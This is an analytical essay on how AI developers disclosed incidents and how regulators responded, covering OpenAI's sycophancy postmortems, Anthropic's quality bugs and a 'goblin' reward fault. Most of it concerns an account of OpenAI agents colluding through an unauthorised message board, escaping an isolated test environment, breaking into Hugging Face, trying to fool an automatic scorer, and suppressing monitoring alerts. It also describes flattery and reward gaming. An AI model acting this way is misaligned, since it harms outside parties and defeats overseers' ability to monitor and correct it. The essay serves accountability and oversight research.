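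Even very widespread harm from flattery would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The law defines that as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. If a flattering chatbot persuaded 100 people in separate conversations to stop taking their medication, the total would be high enough, but the harm would not involve the required kind of conduct.

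SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and OpenAI has not published how many it used to train GPT-4o.

New York's final text defines an incident in much the same way as California's but gives companies less time to report one. The shorter deadline applies only to events that meet the definition.

The European rules come closest. OpenAI has signed the EU's code, which commits companies to report serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. If a user had stopped taking medication after HH praised the decision, and had then needed hospital treatment, OpenAI would have had to report the case within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. Besides investigating the causes and describing its response, as it did in the second post, it would have had to say what had happened to the person.

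But OpenAI would have needed to know about the case. In April 2025 it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it was likely to find few incidents to report. The screenshots that users posted that weekend did not establish that anyone had been hurt. Based on the facts it published, OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that its model had behaved badly but had not caused a serious incident.

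Another California law, SB 243, deals more directly with people's emotional use of chatbots. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Officials would learn something about users in distress from these reports, but not that a new version of a model had begun to flatter people or that staff had noticed before launch.

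An American company that released a model like HH now could probably still choose whether to explain it. The attorneys general had asked for something broader. They wanted companies to log sycophantic outputs whether or not anyone could prove an injury. The attorneys general could still sue under general consumer-protection law, but usually only after the harm had occurred. In a different case, over the Hugging Face break-in, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismissed OpenAI's statements as "self-serving".

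### Responses outside the United States

In Canada, the government of British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham indicated that countries should agree on international principles before Britain passes a dedicated AI law.

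Disclosure and independent checks together would let outsiders verify accounts like OpenAI's. But Burnham's main concern was AI improving itself without human direction, which has little to do with sycophancy. Governments that define an incident as a loss of human control will leave out updates like HH, as California and New York have. A definition closer to the EU's would include serious harm to mental health, though companies would still need to look for that harm.

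## Whether detailed incident accounts became the accepted practice

American companies could still mostly choose whether to explain a fault like HH, and some did. Anthropic published a postmortem in September 2025 on why its Claude models had been giving worse answers. OpenAI published one in April 2026 on its models' tendency to mention goblins, and a far longer one that August, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. There is no evidence that the May 2025 posts inspired any of these. Software companies had been publishing accounts of their outages for years, and Anthropic's faults were much like an outage.

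Officials seem to have left the Claude and goblin accounts alone. California sued over the break-in.

### Worse answers, and goblins

Users noticed Claude's decline before Anthropic did, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) dates their reports to August and early September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic had sent some requests to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often picked lower-quality responses. The company admitted that its staff had missed the problems for too long. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of dated status notices, shows that the company had found the causes by 12 September and published the postmortem five days later, as promised.

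Anthropic also denied that its problems were deliberate, much as OpenAI had when it called sycophancy a bug. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quoted the company's assurance that it never lowers quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders could compare Claude's answers from week to week, but they couldn't inspect the servers to verify this claim. Willison was glad to have the detail anyway. Anthropic wrote that it did not typically share so much about its infrastructure and had made an exception because the problems were so complex, which suggests that such detailed accounts were not its normal practice.

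The goblin account is closer to OpenAI's second post, because the company again traced odd behaviour to a training reward. OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from* (2026) exactly a year after its first post on sycophancy. In it, the company wrote that users had found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in their checks. They found that ChatGPT's use of it had risen by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1's launch. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming and traced the cause only months later, after staff and users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4.

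Most of the goblin mentions came from conversations in which users had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. These conversations produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other conversations. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to favour the answers with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked. The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting, partly, OpenAI thought, because it had reused the model's own answers as training examples. OpenAI's first sycophancy post had offered a choice of personalities as part of the remedy for flattery, and training one of those personalities had now caused a different fault.

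This is better evidence than OpenAI published about HH. OpenAI identified the reward, made a like-for-like comparison and reported how often the reward favoured the fault. It did not report retraining a model without that reward, which would have been a stronger test. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so the company added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people found and discussed this instruction before OpenAI published its explanation.

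OpenAI's account of the goblin problem added almost nothing to its legal exposure, because the problem had hurt nobody and OpenAI had no overruled warning to disclose. The account shows that OpenAI can explain a training fault in detail when it wants to, but not that it would be equally open about a fault that had harmed people.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It meant the agents to work separately, without internet access. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

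Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the connection on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation.

How OpenAI found out is in dispute. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and it later dated the alert to 19 July. But the California Attorney General wrote that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Both versions may be partly true. In its technical report, OpenAI said it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials before it concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The first messages between the companies would show who told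 whom. Either way, Hugging Face had spotted the intrusion several days earlier.

As in 2025, OpenAI published a short account and then a long one. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail by 24 July, when OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Fortune also noted that Hugging Face published its own 23-page report days later, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post. Nobody outside OpenAI had been able to publish a similar report after HH. Users had screenshots of the chatbot's replies, but Hugging Face had records from its own servers and did not need OpenAI's permission to publish its findings.

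The most damaging parts of OpenAI's long account, published on 26 August, concerned warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. According to the technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI blocked some of the routes the agents had used and restarted its tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

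OpenAI included the June alert in the technical report but left it out of the 16-entry timeline in its summary, which far more people were likely to read. It conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It didn't explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The second post on sycophancy likewise contained more about the technical fault than about the people who decided to go ahead.

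OpenAI's explanation again involved rewards. It found that training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to cheat in the hacking tests. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These were 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed with each other, so OpenAI blamed the attack partly on agents persisting with tasks they could not do.

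Some of the new promises were firmer than those of May 2025. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also requires monitoring the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests that involve tools. Both rules are precise enough for someone inside the company to tell whether staff have followed them, but people outside would need the logs to check.

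### What METR could examine

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate, which it had not done after HH. METR, which evaluates AI models, had urged companies to log such incidents systematically. According to The Decoder, it argued that independent researchers should ideally investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice and increased the number of agent transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

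The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's first post had said that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. METR, which investigated independently, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. By then, 15 state attorneys general had repeated OpenAI's first explanation as fact, writing to the company that its agent meant "to steal an answer key".

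But METR's review left out most of what a regulator would want to know. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public, although METR said that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

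METR wrote that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this concern had affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its findings. It had too much material to read by hand, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it.

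METR therefore checked the agents' actions much more thoroughly than those of OpenAI's staff. For example, OpenAI relied on its own tests when it wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is important because OpenAI's plan depends heavily on such monitoring.

### From a preservation demand to a lawsuit

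The 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, 13 days after its first post, without waiting for its full report. By contrast, the December 2025 letter came seven months after the second sycophancy post. In the new letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and to stop running such tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly. They warned of court sanctions if OpenAI failed to preserve the records and litigation followed, but the letter alone could not force the company to stop testing.

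The officials took their description of the tests directly from OpenAI's post. They also quoted its 28 July admission that models had used exposed credentials on other services, and demanded everything related to those cases. This is how officials would use candour if the evidence argument is right. But they also cited Hugging Face's report and articles by Reuters and the BBC.

One category of records covered any internal review of the intrusion and any public statements about it. With those records, a lawyer could compare what OpenAI had found with what it published. Nobody outside the company has publicly made that comparison for the second sycophancy post.

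California took longer to act but went further. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September 2025 that he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by OpenAI's response to concerns about children's safety. A year later he opened an investigation into the break-in. He served a subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance.

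Bonta objected to OpenAI's responses to subpoenas as well as its tests. According to the state, the company provided public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this part of the suit as accusing OpenAI of stonewalling. California did not accept published accounts as a substitute for records.

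The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The rest may have been minor, and California says OpenAI refused to describe them all in detail. But if the figures are right, anyone relying on OpenAI's published accounts would have missed most of the incidents, however thorough each account was.

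OpenAI responded by pointing to what it had published. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" and that California seemed to be singling it out over a problem every major AI company had found. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reported that Bonta used OpenAI's disclosures against it, including one from October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the monitoring called for in its own Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. Critics had similarly judged HH by the published Model Spec, but California can ask a judge to impose penalties.

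OpenAI kept adding commitments while this went on. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two days before the September subpoena, proposed guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI called the guidelines an "aspirational north star", so they were not yet a rule that could stop a training run. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company, under protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing findings. Two days later, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covered containment, monitoring and the disclosure of incidents.

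The embedded assessors are a real change from 2025, and they could tell the public things that a system card leaves out. But they are there at OpenAI's invitation, which a regulator with a subpoena would not need.

### Lost patience, or a victim with its own records

| | Flattery, 2025 | Claude's answers, 2025 | Goblins, 2026 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Some testers, then users | Users | Users and staff | OpenAI staff saw early signs; Hugging Face detected the attack |
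| Who investigated | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and state officials |
| What outsiders could check | ChatGPT's answers | Claude's answers | ChatGPT's answers and the Codex instruction | Hugging Face's records and, for METR, agents' transcripts |
| What the company promised or did | Eleven promises, mostly about procedure | Changes to internal processes | Removed the reward and built tools for auditing behaviour | Stronger isolation, monitoring and rules for stopping tests |
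| What officials did | Cited the account after seven months; later subpoenaed OpenAI | Apparently nothing | Apparently nothing | Demanded that OpenAI preserve records within two weeks; California later sued |

Officials may have responded more harshly in 2026 because they had lost patience with companies' accounts of themselves. Some had taken a harder line before July, since Florida's suit and the multistate subpoena both came in June. Bonta also moved from encouragement to a lawsuit, but his 2025 comments were about children and chatbots, while his 2026 suit was about hacking. Families had also alleged more deaths and breakdowns by then, so officials may have been reacting to new evidence of harm rather than to a year of unconvincing explanations.

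The other explanation is that the break-in was more serious and had a victim outside the company. This fits the August letter better, because the attorneys general wrote before OpenAI had published its full account, so they cannot have been rejecting it, and they objected mostly to the testing itself. It would also explain why nobody investigated the goblin incident.

Seriousness alone is not quite enough, however. By late August 2025 the Raine family had alleged that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death, which most people would think worse than unauthorised access to five datasets, yet officials did not write to companies about flattery until December. The break-in was much easier to prove because it had a beginning and an end, OpenAI admitted that its models had done it, and the victim was a company with server records and the expertise to interpret them. Someone who came to believe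 a flattering chatbot over several months can rarely give an investigator such clear evidence.

California also had unusual legal leverage over OpenAI. When Bonta cleared the company's corporate restructuring in 2025, it signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He therefore had reason to look into a security failure even if he still trusted OpenAI's public statements.

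The speed in August was probably due mostly to a provable injury to another company. Impatience better explains what happened after California's subpoena, since the state sued only 47 days later and complained at length about the answers it had received. But Bonta had lost patience with OpenAI's replies to a legal demand, which is weaker evidence that officials in general had stopped accepting voluntary postmortems.

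Another developer's break-in would be a good test if it had an outside victim and the developer explained it just as fully. If officials pursued that company equally hard over a first offence, the seriousness of the event would better explain how they treated OpenAI, whereas if they were satisfied with its account, OpenAI's history would matter more. Anthropic has reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat, but those incidents are a fair comparison only if they did similar damage to someone else.

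A second flattering update would test the opposite case if the company withdrew it within days, published a full explanation and faced no claim that anyone had been harmed. If officials then demanded the internal records within weeks, they would be showing a distrust they did not express publicly in May 2025.

California's own files could help sooner. If its lawyers were preparing to sue before OpenAI's answers to the subpoena were due, those answers cannot have been the main reason. Memos citing OpenAI's earlier promises would suggest that the state had lost patience, while memos about the danger to other companies' networks would suggest that the break-in itself was the reason. A settlement would also help, because the state would have to weigh tighter controls on testing against getting the records of the incidents OpenAI had not made public.
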